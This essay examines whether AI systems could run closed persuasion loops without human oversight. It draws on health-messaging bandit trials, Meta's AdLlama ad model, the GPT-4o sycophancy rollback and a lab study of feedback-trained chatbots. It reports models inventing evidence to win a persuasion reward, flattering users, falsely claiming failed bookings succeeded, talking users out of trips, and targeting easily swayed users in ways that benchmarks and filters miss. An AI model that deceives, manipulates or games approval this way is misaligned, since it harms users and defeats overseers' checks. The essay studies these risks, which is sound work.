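# Whether AI systems could run autonomous persuasion loops without human oversight

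## What a persuasion loop is and where people stand in it

A persuasion loop is a repeated cycle in which a system sends messages to people, measures how they respond and changes its later messages accordingly. Fundraisers and advertisers ran such loops by mail, sending two versions of a letter, counting the replies and keeping the better version. Language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to write and answer in ordinary prose, can now do the writing and a good part of the remaining work. Whether AI systems could run the entire cycle, with no person approving what goes out, depends partly on their abilities and partly on what people choose to check.

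*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. This includes both a doctor explaining why a patient should stop smoking and a fraudster deceiving a victim. The paper distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that the other person can weigh, from manipulation, which bypasses the person's capacity to reason, for instance by misrepresenting information. Coercion, which takes options away, and nudging, which rearranges them, are related but distinct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a similar distinction but emphasises that manipulation works without the target's full awareness or understanding. A persuasion loop can use any of these forms of influence.

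The words "directed at" limit the definition to persuasion that has an aim. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) quotes a broader definition from Burtell and Woodside, "a process by which AI systems alter the beliefs of their users", which doesn't mention an aim. Under that definition, even an AI system's weather forecast could count as persuasion. A persuasion loop needs an aim to guide it, so the narrower definition fits it better, but it leaves unclear whether to include a system that presses people towards something when nobody gave it that aim.

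### The six steps

Take an invented charity that pays for cataract operations and raises money by email. When staff do everything, one appeal goes like this.

1. **Set the objective.** The director wants the appeal to do as well as possible.
2. **Choose the audience.** The fundraising manager picks ten thousand past donors and leaves out anyone who gave last month.
3. **Write.** A copywriter drafts two emails. One tells the story of a single patient, the other explains what an operation costs.
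4. **Deliver.** An assistant sends each email to half the list.
5. **Measure.** Two weeks later somebody counts. The patient's story brought in 100 gifts averaging £20, the email about costs 70 gifts averaging £40.
6. **Revise.** The copywriter starts on the next appeal with those figures on her desk.

The email with the patient's story brought in more donors, but the other email raised more money, £2,800 to £2,000. The copywriter can ask the director which result "as well as possible" meant. Software will increase whatever quantity it has been given, which is called its objective.

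The charity has a good feedback signal, meaning what it can observe of its audience. Gifts arrive within days, can be counted, and are close to what the charity wants. Most persuaders have to use a proxy, a signal that stands in for the outcome. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a study that judged persuasiveness by likes. From 180 million promotional tweets, the researchers took pairs by the same author that were close together in time and similar in meaning but had very different numbers of likes. This holds the author and the moment roughly constant, but likes don't measure purchases. If the charity scored its emails by how many people opened them, the subject line "Problem with your last donation" would beat an honest one, and the loop would produce more misleading subject lines.

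Even the amount people donate can be a proxy, if a charity wants them to keep giving. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had a language model and professional canvassers each try to persuade people online to give part of a £1 study bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the model raised giving by about 21 pence a person and the canvassers by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered the same people a new donation decision and detected no effect from either the model or the canvassers.

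Software can take over the charity's steps. Mailing programs have long handled delivery, and the donation page counts the gifts. A statistical model can rank donors by how likely they are to give. A language model can write the appeals, and *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports that such models outperform people at this. Given last month's two emails and the amount each raised, the model can draft the next one. Parts of this are already in commercial use. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can AI Raise Money and Not Replace Humans* (2025) describes an "autonomous fundraiser", openly labelled as AI, which more than a dozen colleges and universities piloted with donors by text and email.

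Setting the objective is the step people tend to keep, but even then the director may say only "raise money" and let the software choose this week's goal.

A language model on its own only produces text. To carry out the steps in order, it needs a mail account, a browser and access to the donor list. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools like these to pursue a goal, choosing and carrying out a series of actions. In a definition that *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (2026) calls useful, the model repeatedly selects actions and receives feedback from its environment. An agent that emails donors and reads their answers has most of the parts of a persuasion loop.

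A public experiment called AI Village gives some evidence of how well agents manage such a job. In 2025 the non-profit Sage gave four agents a computer each and told them to raise money for a charity. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that over 30 days, at about two hours a day, they raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. The best agent set up a donation page, tweeted, and sent out a press release. It also wrote thank-you emails to an address it had made up, until a person pointed out that the address did not exist. Staff had to urge the agents to stop writing progress reports.

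### Automation and closed loops

An open loop produces and posts messages without adjusting to how the audience responds. A program that posts a thousand prepared messages is an open loop, even though it is automated. The charity would have one if it wrote twelve appeals in January and let its mailing software send one each month.

The loop is closed when the measured response changes the next message without a person passing on the information. Suppose the charity automates everything except that the manager checks each month how much money came in and tells the language model what to try next. Machines do nearly all the work, but the loop still depends on her and stops when she is away.

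Closing the loop takes little intelligence. In the first mailing, the patient's story earned 40 pence per recipient and the email about costs earned 56. A short program could send the better earner to 90% of recipients from then on, send the other to the remaining 10% in case the first result was a fluke, and update the averages after every batch. This would be a closed persuasion loop, even though the program writes no text and needs no knowledge of cataracts. Automated advertising has long worked along these lines. Conversely, an influence operation (a coordinated effort to shift public opinion that conceals who is behind it) can use fluent AI-written posts without any loop, so fluency is poor evidence of a closed loop.

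### Two speeds of adaptation

A language model can adapt its persuasion within one conversation. If a donor replies to a charity's email that she gave last year and never heard what became of the money, the model can address that complaint in its next message. This takes seconds and requires almost no extra work, because the earlier messages are already part of the model's input. *Weaponising AI* (Olejnik, 2026) describes a hypothetical political version, in which a system learns that a voter cares more about schools than transit and reframes its case on housing accordingly.

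Adaptation across an audience is slower, and somebody has to build it. The system must keep records of many conversations, score them, and use the scores to change how it approaches the next person. The donor's complaint would then change the appeal everyone receives.

Arguing over several rounds seems to make models more persuasive. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had models argue for a claim either in one message or over three rounds. The strongest, DeepSeek-R1, moved its audience by an average of 0.23 points on a seven-point scale with one message and 1.27 points with three rounds. All seven models did better with more rounds, but three rounds also mean more text, so some of the gain may come from quantity. The audience was also another language model. Forty-five people checked transcripts, and their judgments suggest that the simulated listener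 shifted its views in sensible directions and proportions, but this doesn't show that a person would have moved as far.

AI's persuasive advantage may well come mostly from how much it writes. In experiments on political attitudes, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat champion debaters, but it wrote 294 words per reply while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. In the donation trial, researchers gave the model one fixed strategy, which was to present concrete facts about what a gift achieves. The model could respond to each person, but its instructions did not change based on whether earlier people donated. The trial therefore shows what a model can do by adapting within a conversation, but not whether it can improve its strategy from one conversation to the next.

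At the slow speed, a loop can choose between messages, as in the nine-in-ten program, or change the model itself. Developers usually change the model through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes higher-scoring outputs more likely. Asking people to score every output is slow, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the scores. The charity could train a reward model on its old emails and the money each one raised, then train the writing model on its scores for a hundred thousand drafts without sending any. The writing model can learn to exploit any mistake in the reward model.

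Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, show how an objective can go wrong here even when the score measures exactly what it claims to measure. They turned trials from London's Old Bailey into a game in which one model plays the prosecutor for three turns and another plays the juror, who reports a probability of conviction after each turn. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the prosecutor's reward was

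*reward = juror's final belief − juror's initial belief.*

With a juror who started at 0.1, a hundred steps of training raised the average shift from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller of the two main models. Invented evidence also rose, from about one claim per game to more than six. Nobody had asked the model to lie, but the reward did not measure honesty. Honest methods such as logical appeals were also associated with larger shifts, so lying was not the only way to increase the shift.

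The charity's equivalent would be an email about a patient who does not exist. A simulated juror may be easier to fool than a donor, but the people in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were also poor at detecting falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of its claims that were false.

### Four degrees of human involvement

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult someone before every action. Its scale has five levels, in which the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. For persuasion, a cruder division based on who sees the messages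 and who wanted them is enough.

Under **message approval**, a person must accept each message before it goes out, so the loop runs without human oversight only if the approval has become empty. Feng and colleagues warn of this as rubber stamping, where users who have stopped paying attention approve things they never meant to. Volume and speed make this more likely. If the charity personalises all ten thousand emails and the copywriter spends thirty seconds on each, she needs 83 hours. In a live chat where the software answers in under a second, she has no time to review the messages.

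**Supervision.** A person watches the running system and can stop or correct it. The charity's manager reads a sample of emails and monitors complaints. This kind of oversight is absent when nobody is watching, or when the person watching finds out about a problem too late, since stopping the system does not recall what it has already sent.

With **goal and limits only**, the director tells the system to raise money, to write only to past donors and never more than twice a month, and then leaves it alone. The design doesn't require anyone to read the messages, so leaving them unread is not neglect. The outcome depends on whether the limits anticipate what the software will do. The blogger Simon Willison recounts that at Christmas 2025 the organisers of AI Village gave their agents the goal "Do random acts of kindness", and the agents chose to send the programmer Rob Pike an email he did not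 want.

In **unrequested persuasion**, nobody asked the system to persuade anyone. Suppose the charity has an agent that reconciles its accounts, and the agent writes to a donor urging her to pay a pledge early so that the books balance. The lack of oversight is more serious here because no one knows there is any persuasion to oversee, and a member of staff who read the email might think it was routine. Language models can also persuade unasked in ordinary chat. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) audits them for this by generating everyday conversations and looking for persuasion in the replies.

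According to ERA Portal Austria's *AI Ethics Guidelines*, European ethics guidelines describe human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command approaches. These match message approval, supervision and goal-setting fairly well, respectively. None matches unrequested persuasion, because all three presuppose that somebody knows what the system is for.

### Three assumptions

A system runs an autonomous persuasion loop only if it has a persuasive objective, has access to a useful feedback signal, and sends messages that no person reviews. Any one of these conditions can fail on its own. The charity's software might be set up only to send receipts. It might be set up to raise money, but the gifts arrive by bank transfer months later, with nothing to connect them to an email. Or it might have both the objective and the signal, but a copywriter reads every draft. Judging a real case therefore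 requires knowing who set the goal, what feedback the system had access to, and what a person reviewed.

AI Village is a fair first test case because its organisers repeated the charity experiment in April 2026. AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026) was written by a language model and carries a warning that it may contain inaccuracies. People set the goal, which was plainly persuasive. The agents could see the running total and read comments. One supporter complained that the agents' thank-you letter generator felt like lying and suggested that they build a game. The agents acted on such advice, sometimes within minutes. The organisers introduced a tool that agents had to use to request approval for unsolicited outreach, but the rest of the campaign ran almost entirely without human involvement.

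The agents' campaign had a persuasive objective, some feedback and partial review. The feedback was the weakest of these. The campaign ended with $510 from 17 donors, far too few to show which wording worked better, so whatever the agents learned about persuading people came mostly from a handful of strangers who told them what was wrong.

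## Health text messages and Facebook advertisements that learn from responses

In the simplest closed persuasion loops in use, people write the messages in advance, and an algorithm chooses which one to send each recipient, measures what the recipient does next and adjusts its later choices. Health researchers have run loops like this for about a decade, mostly to get people to walk more. They have usually tested them in randomised trials, so there is decent evidence on whether the learning improves results.

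*Encouraging Physical Activity in Patients With Diabetes* (Yom-Tov, Feraru and colleagues, 2017) describes an early trial of 27 people with type 2 diabetes who took no regular exercise. Each patient agreed on a weekly activity target with a doctor and installed an app that used the phone's motion sensor to detect walks of ten minutes or more. For 20 of the patients, a program chose each morning whether to tell the patient to exercise more, praise progress against the patient's own plan, say that the patient was exercising more than the average person in their group, or send nothing. The other seven got the same reminder every week.

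The program selected messages by a fixed, partly random rule for the first three months and by an algorithm after that. Every day the algorithm refitted a statistical model that predicted the next day's change in activity from the patient's age, sex, recent exercise and the time since each message was last sent. It favoured the option with the best predicted change, but the researchers gave every option at least a 10% chance of being selected.

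The patients who got the algorithm's messages walked more and faster over the 26 weeks, and their blood sugar fell by more than the control group's. But the control group was tiny, started with worse blood sugar, and got messages once a week instead of daily, so the comparison can't separate the effect of learning from that of more frequent messages. The algorithm's predictions gradually improved as data came in, which is better evidence of learning.

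The doctor and patient set the goal, and the feedback signal, measured walking, was very close to the outcome they wanted. The researchers wrote every message, but nobody reviewed the daily choice of which message each patient got.

### How a bandit algorithm chooses

Statisticians call algorithms of this kind bandits, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler facing several machines with unknown odds has to divide her coins between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might be better. A messaging program that always sends the message with the best results so far has a similar problem, because those early results may have been a fluke, but continuing to test every message equally wastes messages on the weaker ones. A contextual bandit also uses facts about the recipient, so it can send different messages to a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old.

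Thompson sampling is one way to strike the balance. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over each message's true success rate, which is wide when there is little data and narrows as results come in. Suppose a clinic has two texts, A and B, and counts a success when the patient takes a walk that day. Before any data arrive, the algorithm treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, a uniform prior written as Beta(1,1). Each success for a text adds one to the first number in its distribution, and each failure adds one to the second.

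If A succeeds 6 times in 10 and B succeeds 3 times in 10, the distributions become

*A: Beta(1 + 6, 1 + 4) = Beta(7,5), with a mean of 7/12, or about 0.58*

*B: Beta(1 + 3, 1 + 7) = Beta(4,8), with a mean of 4/12, or about 0.33.*

To choose the next message, the algorithm draws one random number from each distribution and sends the message with the higher number. Ten trials of each message is not much evidence, so the distributions overlap. A's number is higher about nine times in ten, and the algorithm sends B the rest of the time. If B's early results were poor only by chance, those extra trials will show it.

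If the same success rates held over 100 trials each, the distributions would narrow to Beta(61,41) and Beta(31,71), and B would win far fewer than one draw in 10,000. Thompson sampling would therefore almost stop choosing B without anyone adjusting it, while the charity's nine-in-ten program from earlier would keep using the worse email for 10% of its mailing indefinitely.

The calculation uses only counts of successes and failures. It would run in exactly the same way if message A were false.

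### Larger trials

To test whether the learning helps, a trial needs a comparison group that gets the same messages chosen at random. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with such a group. The analysis covered 168 people with both diabetes and symptoms of depression over 24 weeks. One group got only a weekly text asking about mood. Another got daily messages picked at random from a bank. A third got messages from the same bank, but a Thompson sampling algorithm picked the type of message and the time of day. Daily steps rose by 19% in the algorithm's group, compared with 1.6% in the random-message group and 3.9% in the group that got only the weekly question.

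The algorithm's group also received more messages than the random group. "No message" was one of the random options, so the random group got no feedback message on about 20% of occasions and no motivational message on about 24%, compared with 6% and 9% under the algorithm. A rule of always sending something might therefore have captured some of the benefit without personalisation.

The newest trial, PEARL, is reported by Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026) in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*. It randomised 13,463 unpaid users of Fitbit, Google's activity tracker, in the United States in 2024. Lee, Hegde and colleagues credit earlier research with showing that the approach could work, citing the trial by Aguilera and colleagues and HeartSteps, a series of studies of phone prompts to be active. They note that such studies typically had tens to hundreds of participants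 and that many paid their participants.

Three groups got one message a day for 60 days from a library of about 155, and a fourth got no messages from the trial. Behavioural scientists wrote most of the library. A language model drafted five to ten messages for each theme, and the scientists checked those before use. One of the three groups got messages chosen at random. In another, a fixed rule matched messages to the obstacles that participants had reported in a survey, such as trouble with planning. In the last, a contextual bandit chose one of six themes and one of two times of day every night. Its reward was the proportional change in steps over the 24 hours after a message, so if someone who normally walks 5,000 steps walked 5,500, the reward was 0.1. The bandit was retrained every week on results from everyone in its group.

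| Extra daily steps in the bandit's group, compared with | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 296 | 210 |
| Messages chosen at random | 218 | 147 |
| Messages matched to a survey | 238 | 135 |

All three differences were statistically significant in the first month. In the second month, which the researchers had chosen in advance as their main test, only the difference from no messages was significant. That comparison was not among the four they had specified as primary, and none of those four was significant. The analysis covers only 7,711 people, 57% of those randomised, because many withdrew, turned out to be ineligible or provided too little data. The second-month estimates still favour the bandit, so the benefit may be real but too small for the trial to confirm.

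PEARL's algorithm was cruder than Thompson sampling. It sent the message with the best predicted result a set share of the time and otherwise picked at random. The paper is inconsistent about that share, because its formula implies that 70–80% of picks were random, while its explanation implies 20–30%. If the formula is right, the study was a weak test of choosing messages by prediction.

In PEARL, matching messages to people's self-reported obstacles by a fixed rule did no better than picking messages at random. The bandit chose among the same theory-based themes and used the same survey answers, but it also adjusted to how much people walked, and it did better than the fixed rule for the first month. Participants could give each message a thumbs up or down, but these ratings were not among the most useful inputs for predicting who would walk, so what people say they like may be a poor guide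 to what changes their behavior.

### AdLlama

A bandit with a fixed library can only choose among messages someone has already written. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, used audience responses to train the model that writes the ads. Their model, AdLlama, powered a Facebook tool that suggests variations on text an advertiser types in. The tool's earlier models were trained to imitate a curated set of rewritten ads, without data on which wording got results.

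Meta, which owns Facebook, had plenty of that information. Advertisers often test several texts for one ad while keeping the picture, title and target audience the same. The researchers took pairs of such texts and marked the one with the higher click-through rate (the share of views that lead to a click) as the winner. They then trained a reward model, *r*, to give winners higher scores, using a standard formula called Bradley–Terry:

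*probability that text A beats text B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))*

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a text that leads by one point has a 73% chance. The researchers also tried training a model to predict each text's click-through rate directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts, which is mainly what a model needs to do when choosing between two ads for the same bookshop.

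The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the writing model on the reward model's scores. The full quantity it maximised was

*score − β × (drift from the original model) − α × (length),*

where β and α set how heavily the penalties count. The drift penalty discourages strange text that happens to fool the reward model. The length penalty is there because the model otherwise tended to write ads that were too long.

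For ten weeks from February 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or the newer imitation model. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate, roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%, or two extra clicks per thousand views. The reported standard error is compatible with a gain anywhere from under 1% to about 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also made more variations of their ads, 19.9 on average instead of 16.8. Facebook's delivery system favours the variations that perform best, so some of the gain may come from giving that system more to choose from. Everyone who wrote the paper works at Meta or used to work there.

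Advertisers wrote the original text and had to select each variation before Facebook could show it. They could edit or ignore the suggestions, and could run at most five versions of an ad. This was a fairly strong form of message approval, because a shop owner choosing among five short texts can read them all.

Once the advertiser had approved the versions, the delivery system showed the better performers more often with no person involved, a closed loop much like those in the health trials. The writing model was not part of a closed loop, because it was trained once on old records and received no results from its own ads during the test. Jiang and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest retraining the model repeatedly on the performance of AI-written ads.

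They also suggest weighting the reward by how likely advertisers are to select a text. The model would then learn to get its texts past the advertisers who review them, as well as to attract clicks. Training on people's approval can also have harmful side effects.

This test compared AdLlama with another language model, so the result doesn't show how AI-written ads compare with human ones. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison by asking people which ads they preferred. In a study of 400 people, the results were about even for ads tailored to personality traits, with 51.1% preferring the AI's ads and 48.9% the human experts'. A second study of 800 people used ads built on general principles of persuasion, such as appeals to authority or to what other people do, and the AI's ads won by 59.1% to 40.9%. People were less likely to prefer an ad if they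 recognised it as AI-made, but the AI's ads still led overall. People who say they prefer an ad may not click on it or buy the product. Still, a need for human copywriters doesn't seem to be what keeps people in these loops.

### How much Meta and Google have automated

By late 2026 Meta had automated far more than text suggestions. *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026) describes a suite of tools that lets advertisers hand decisions to Meta's software. The advertiser supplies an objective, a budget, a country and a set of images and texts, and the software decides who sees which version, where and at what price. Meta tells developers that one bundle of features, "standard enhancements", automatically makes several variations of an ad and shows each account the variation that account is most likely to respond to. Google has sold a broadly similar product, Performance Max, since 2021. The advertiser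 provides a goal, a budget and raw material, and the software assembles and places the ads.

According to Marketing Brew's *How Meta's AI push is changing ad creation* (2026), advertisers on Meta used to aim a fixed campaign at carefully chosen groups. Agencies now find it works better to upload many different ads, show them to a broad audience and let Meta's software choose who sees which. One agency calculated that a client's request for 300 pieces would require 1,000, which is a lot for anyone to review.

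Whether a person must review the result depends on the feature, and generated text has the firmest check. Meta's *Get Started with the Generative AI Features on Marketing API* covers advertisers who create ads through their own software. They must opt in to text generation for each ad, and the ad stays paused until it is activated. The document makes advertisers responsible for previewing AI-generated material. But activation takes a single command, and nothing in it shows that a person has read the text. An advertiser could skip the review by writing a program that activates every ad as soon as it is created.

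Meta has turned on other features by default. In a notice to developers, Meta (2023) said it would choose which campaigns used its ad enhancements and turn them on automatically if developers didn't build a screen for previewing the enhanced ads. Three years later, a media director told Marketing Brew that her agency was playing "Whac-A-Mole" with features that Meta had enabled without telling them. A Meta spokesperson responded that since March 2026 the company had saved advertisers' decisions to opt out of its automated creative tools, so new campaigns no longer reverted to the default.

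The complaints continued. In *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*, Rijo (2026) reports that in October 2026 the bookseller Bookshop.org found an illustration in one of its ads that nobody at the company had made. An account update had opted the company into a generative feature. An agency reported that Meta's AI had translated ad copy and generated images for its clients, sometimes in campaigns where nobody had enabled the features, and that it had pulled live ads to remove the changes. In these cases the public saw ads that differed from what the advertisers had approved, so advertisers had to supervise ads after approving them, and they discovered the changes late.

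Meta also planned new contract terms. As the trade magazine Adweek interpreted them, they would make advertisers solely responsible for any changes Meta's AI made, including through features Meta itself had switched on. *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (Southern, 2026) reported on 10 November that Meta had put the terms on hold. Liability gives advertisers a reason to check the AI's changes, but they can't check changes they don't know about.

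All this falls somewhat short of Meta's aim, reported by the Wall Street Journal in June 2025, to automate advertising fully by the end of 2026. According to exchange4media's *Meta aims to fully automate advertising with AI by 2026* (2025), the advertiser would submit a product image and a budget, and the AI would generate the whole ad. Meta never made the aim a public commitment, and Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Aims To Fully Automate Advertising With AI By 2026* attributes the report to "people familiar with the matter".

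Public accounts up to mid-November 2026 don't show that Meta had met it. In June the company announced tools that needed only context and guidance from the advertiser, according to Hale's *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (2026). But a Greek trade report on the launch, advertising.gr's *Meta*, said the new creative platform was still some months away and described it as a place for creative and media teams to work together, with the AI learning from a business's past ads. In October, MediaPost's *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools* (2026) described a studio where marketers make versions of a video by changing its sound, length, captions or ending. By then, choosing the audience and testing versions were largely automatic, but people still did much of the writing and design, partly because they wanted to. Most clients of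 one agency were wary of AI-generated images for legal reasons.

### Whether this is persuasion worth worrying about

These examples may not be persuasion in the worrying sense. Experts wrote or checked the health messages, the patients had volunteered, and 200 extra steps a day is a modest and welcome change. Clicking on an ad doesn't show that a person's beliefs have changed, and an ad that gets more clicks may just describe more clearly something people already wanted.

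I think this is right about the size of the effects, or at least nothing in these studies contradicts it. Both the texts and the ads count as persuasion under the definition from Akbulut and colleagues, but that definition is broad enough to include a reminder from the dentist.

The 2017 diabetes trial is the best evidence that approving messages doesn't make them safe. Yom-Tov and colleagues never divided their patients into groups, so the message telling people that they exercised more than the average person in their group had no basis. The program could also tell patients who had already met their target that they needed to do more. The researchers allowed this deliberately, because restricting the messages would have restricted what the algorithm could learn. On average, activity rose the day after the baseless comparison and fell the day after praise for keeping to one's own plan, so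 an algorithm rewarded for minutes of walking will tend to send the comparison more often.

A reviewer who read those four options in advance would probably have approved them all. But whether "You are exercising more than the average person" is true depends on who gets it and when, and no person was checking that. Approving a library of messages in advance is therefore weaker oversight than approving each message as it goes out, even when the words are identical.

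A learning algorithm can also learn which people are susceptible to which messages. The system that Aguilera and colleagues tested used patients' depression scores to help choose messages, which seems sensible in a clinic. If a gambling company used the same method with deposits as the reward, the algorithm might learn which of the company's approved offers works best on customers who show signs of depression, even if nobody there had decided to target them.

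AdLlama's training objective had terms for clicks, drift and length but none for accuracy, so it could reward a false ad that got clicks. In the courtroom game that Wei and colleagues built, a similar omission led to a sixfold rise in invented evidence. There is no sign that AdLlama made up claims, but the main results that Jiang and colleagues report are about clicks and numbers of ad variations, so they don't rule it out. The safeguard was the advertiser, who knows the product and may face complaints about a false ad, but also profits from the clicks.

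Jiang and colleagues used clicks as a proxy for sales because purchases are too rare to give a steady signal. Clicks are a worse proxy for changes in opinion, since people also click on things that annoy them, but measuring opinion directly costs more because somebody has to ask. The paper nevertheless suggests applying its method to public campaigns on subjects such as vaccination and energy use. The training would need little alteration, provided the campaign could find a better measure than clicks.

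## Chatbots trained on the approval of their users

Companies that train chatbots on their users' ratings want people to like the answers, and usually have no particular belief they want to spread. An answer can earn a good rating by being useful or just by making the user feel good. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he plans to put his savings into a friend's restaurant. A warning that many restaurants fail may annoy him, while praise for his courage will probably please him, and he may then invest with more confidence. Training on ratings like his makes praise more likely, even though the training objective doesn't mention his savings or his beliefs.

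This fault is usually called sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. A model that adopts the user's view can still persuade, because people often half believe something before they act on it, and encouragement can lead them to act. The model is trained only to get high ratings, so any persuasion is a by-product that nobody requested.

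### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained, tested and withdrew it.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

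A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 8 out of 10 and a flattering answer 6, while users rate them 5 and 9. If user ratings make up 30% of the total score, the frank answer wins by 7.1 to 6.9. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. A small change in weighting can therefore reverse which answer the training favours, and the model carries that preference into millions of conversations.

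Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on stored test questions, had experts chat with it, checked its safety and gave it to a small number of users. The stored tests generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the model. Some experts said it felt slightly off or worried about its tone and style, but none named sycophancy. OpenAI staff had been discussing that risk for a while, but the release checks didn't include a test for it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users.

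OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the experts' impressions. It released the update because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The users' approval was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had relied partly on thumbs ratings both to train the model and to evaluate it, so a good result was likely whether or not the answers had improved.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, put ChatGPT's audience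 at 500 million people a week.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics are good, and to give more weight to expert testers' observations. It also said it would revise its use of feedback to favour long-term satisfaction over immediate reactions. This should help in cases like that of the man and his restaurant, because he may feel differently about the praise a year later.

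OpenAI set the goal, and users gave feedback by clicking a thumb icon. People reviewed the model before its release, but nobody reviewed the messages it sent. OpenAI described what the model said to people but did not report measuring what they did as a result. The episode is therefore good evidence that training on approval can change a chatbot's behaviour, but weaker evidence about how far this persuaded anyone.

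### An earlier warning from the laboratory

Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had shown that training on ratings could produce much worse behaviour than flattery. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developers had already trained to behave safely. In each round of training, the model talked to users played by another language model, which rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers then retrained the model to imitate the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations and avoid the lowest-rated sixteenth.

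The experiments covered four settings. In one, users of a therapy chatbot described problems such as drug use or violent urges and rated replies highly when they supported what the users wanted to do, so the model learned to encourage them. In another, users asked whether to try something harmful, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which led many more of them to go ahead. In a third, users asked about politics, and the model learned to agree strongly with even extreme views.

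In the remaining setting, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the error, and they gave poor ratings when the model admitted it. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The model learned to change people's travel plans, though no one had given it that aim, because someone who no longer wants a ticket won't complain about not getting one.

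In these experiments every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, especially in therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the therapy setting with a mix of users, most of whom rated sensible advice higher. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to those users while treating the others properly.

The model learns this targeting because it wins the most approval. Among 1,000 such users, a model that encourages everyone loses the approval of 980, and a model that gives everyone sensible advice loses the approval of 20. A model that can tell the two groups apart pleases all 1,000. Williams and colleagues made this possible by giving the model a short profile of each user, which described some as easily swayed and others as independent. The targeting still emerged when they removed the direct statements that a user was gullible,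 so other clues were enough.

Real chatbots can have similar information. ChatGPT can remember facts about its users. OpenAI found that this memory sometimes made the effects of sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

#### Safeguards that helped in some settings

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. One was to mix ordinary safety training data into every round. Even when this made up as much as three-quarters of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. But it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could make developers more confident in a model that was still harmful.

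The researchers also had another language model read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This worked better, but the results varied between settings and no version of the filter was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead, for example by asking about the weather. This is harder to identify than a false confirmation because a helpful travel agent might ask the same question.

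The model's written reasoning was not much use as a safeguard either. When the researchers asked the trained model to write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They caution that such reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answer.

OpenAI's plan to favour long-term satisfaction may also make manipulation worse. Williams and colleagues cite work suggesting that manipulation would be worse in systems trained to pursue approval over longer periods, because the gain in approval from changing what a person wants takes time to appear. They tried conversations of up to ten turns and saw no significant increase in harm, but the training was unstable, so the question remains open.

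### Why average behaviour can look fine

Suppose a chatbot always behaves badly with 2% of its users and well with everyone else. A reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has an 87% chance of finding at least one bad one. But a standard benchmark (a fixed set of test prompts), however large, may not reveal any bad behavior if its prompts lack the clues that distinguish those users. Williams and colleagues found roughly this pattern when their model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language as it did before training.

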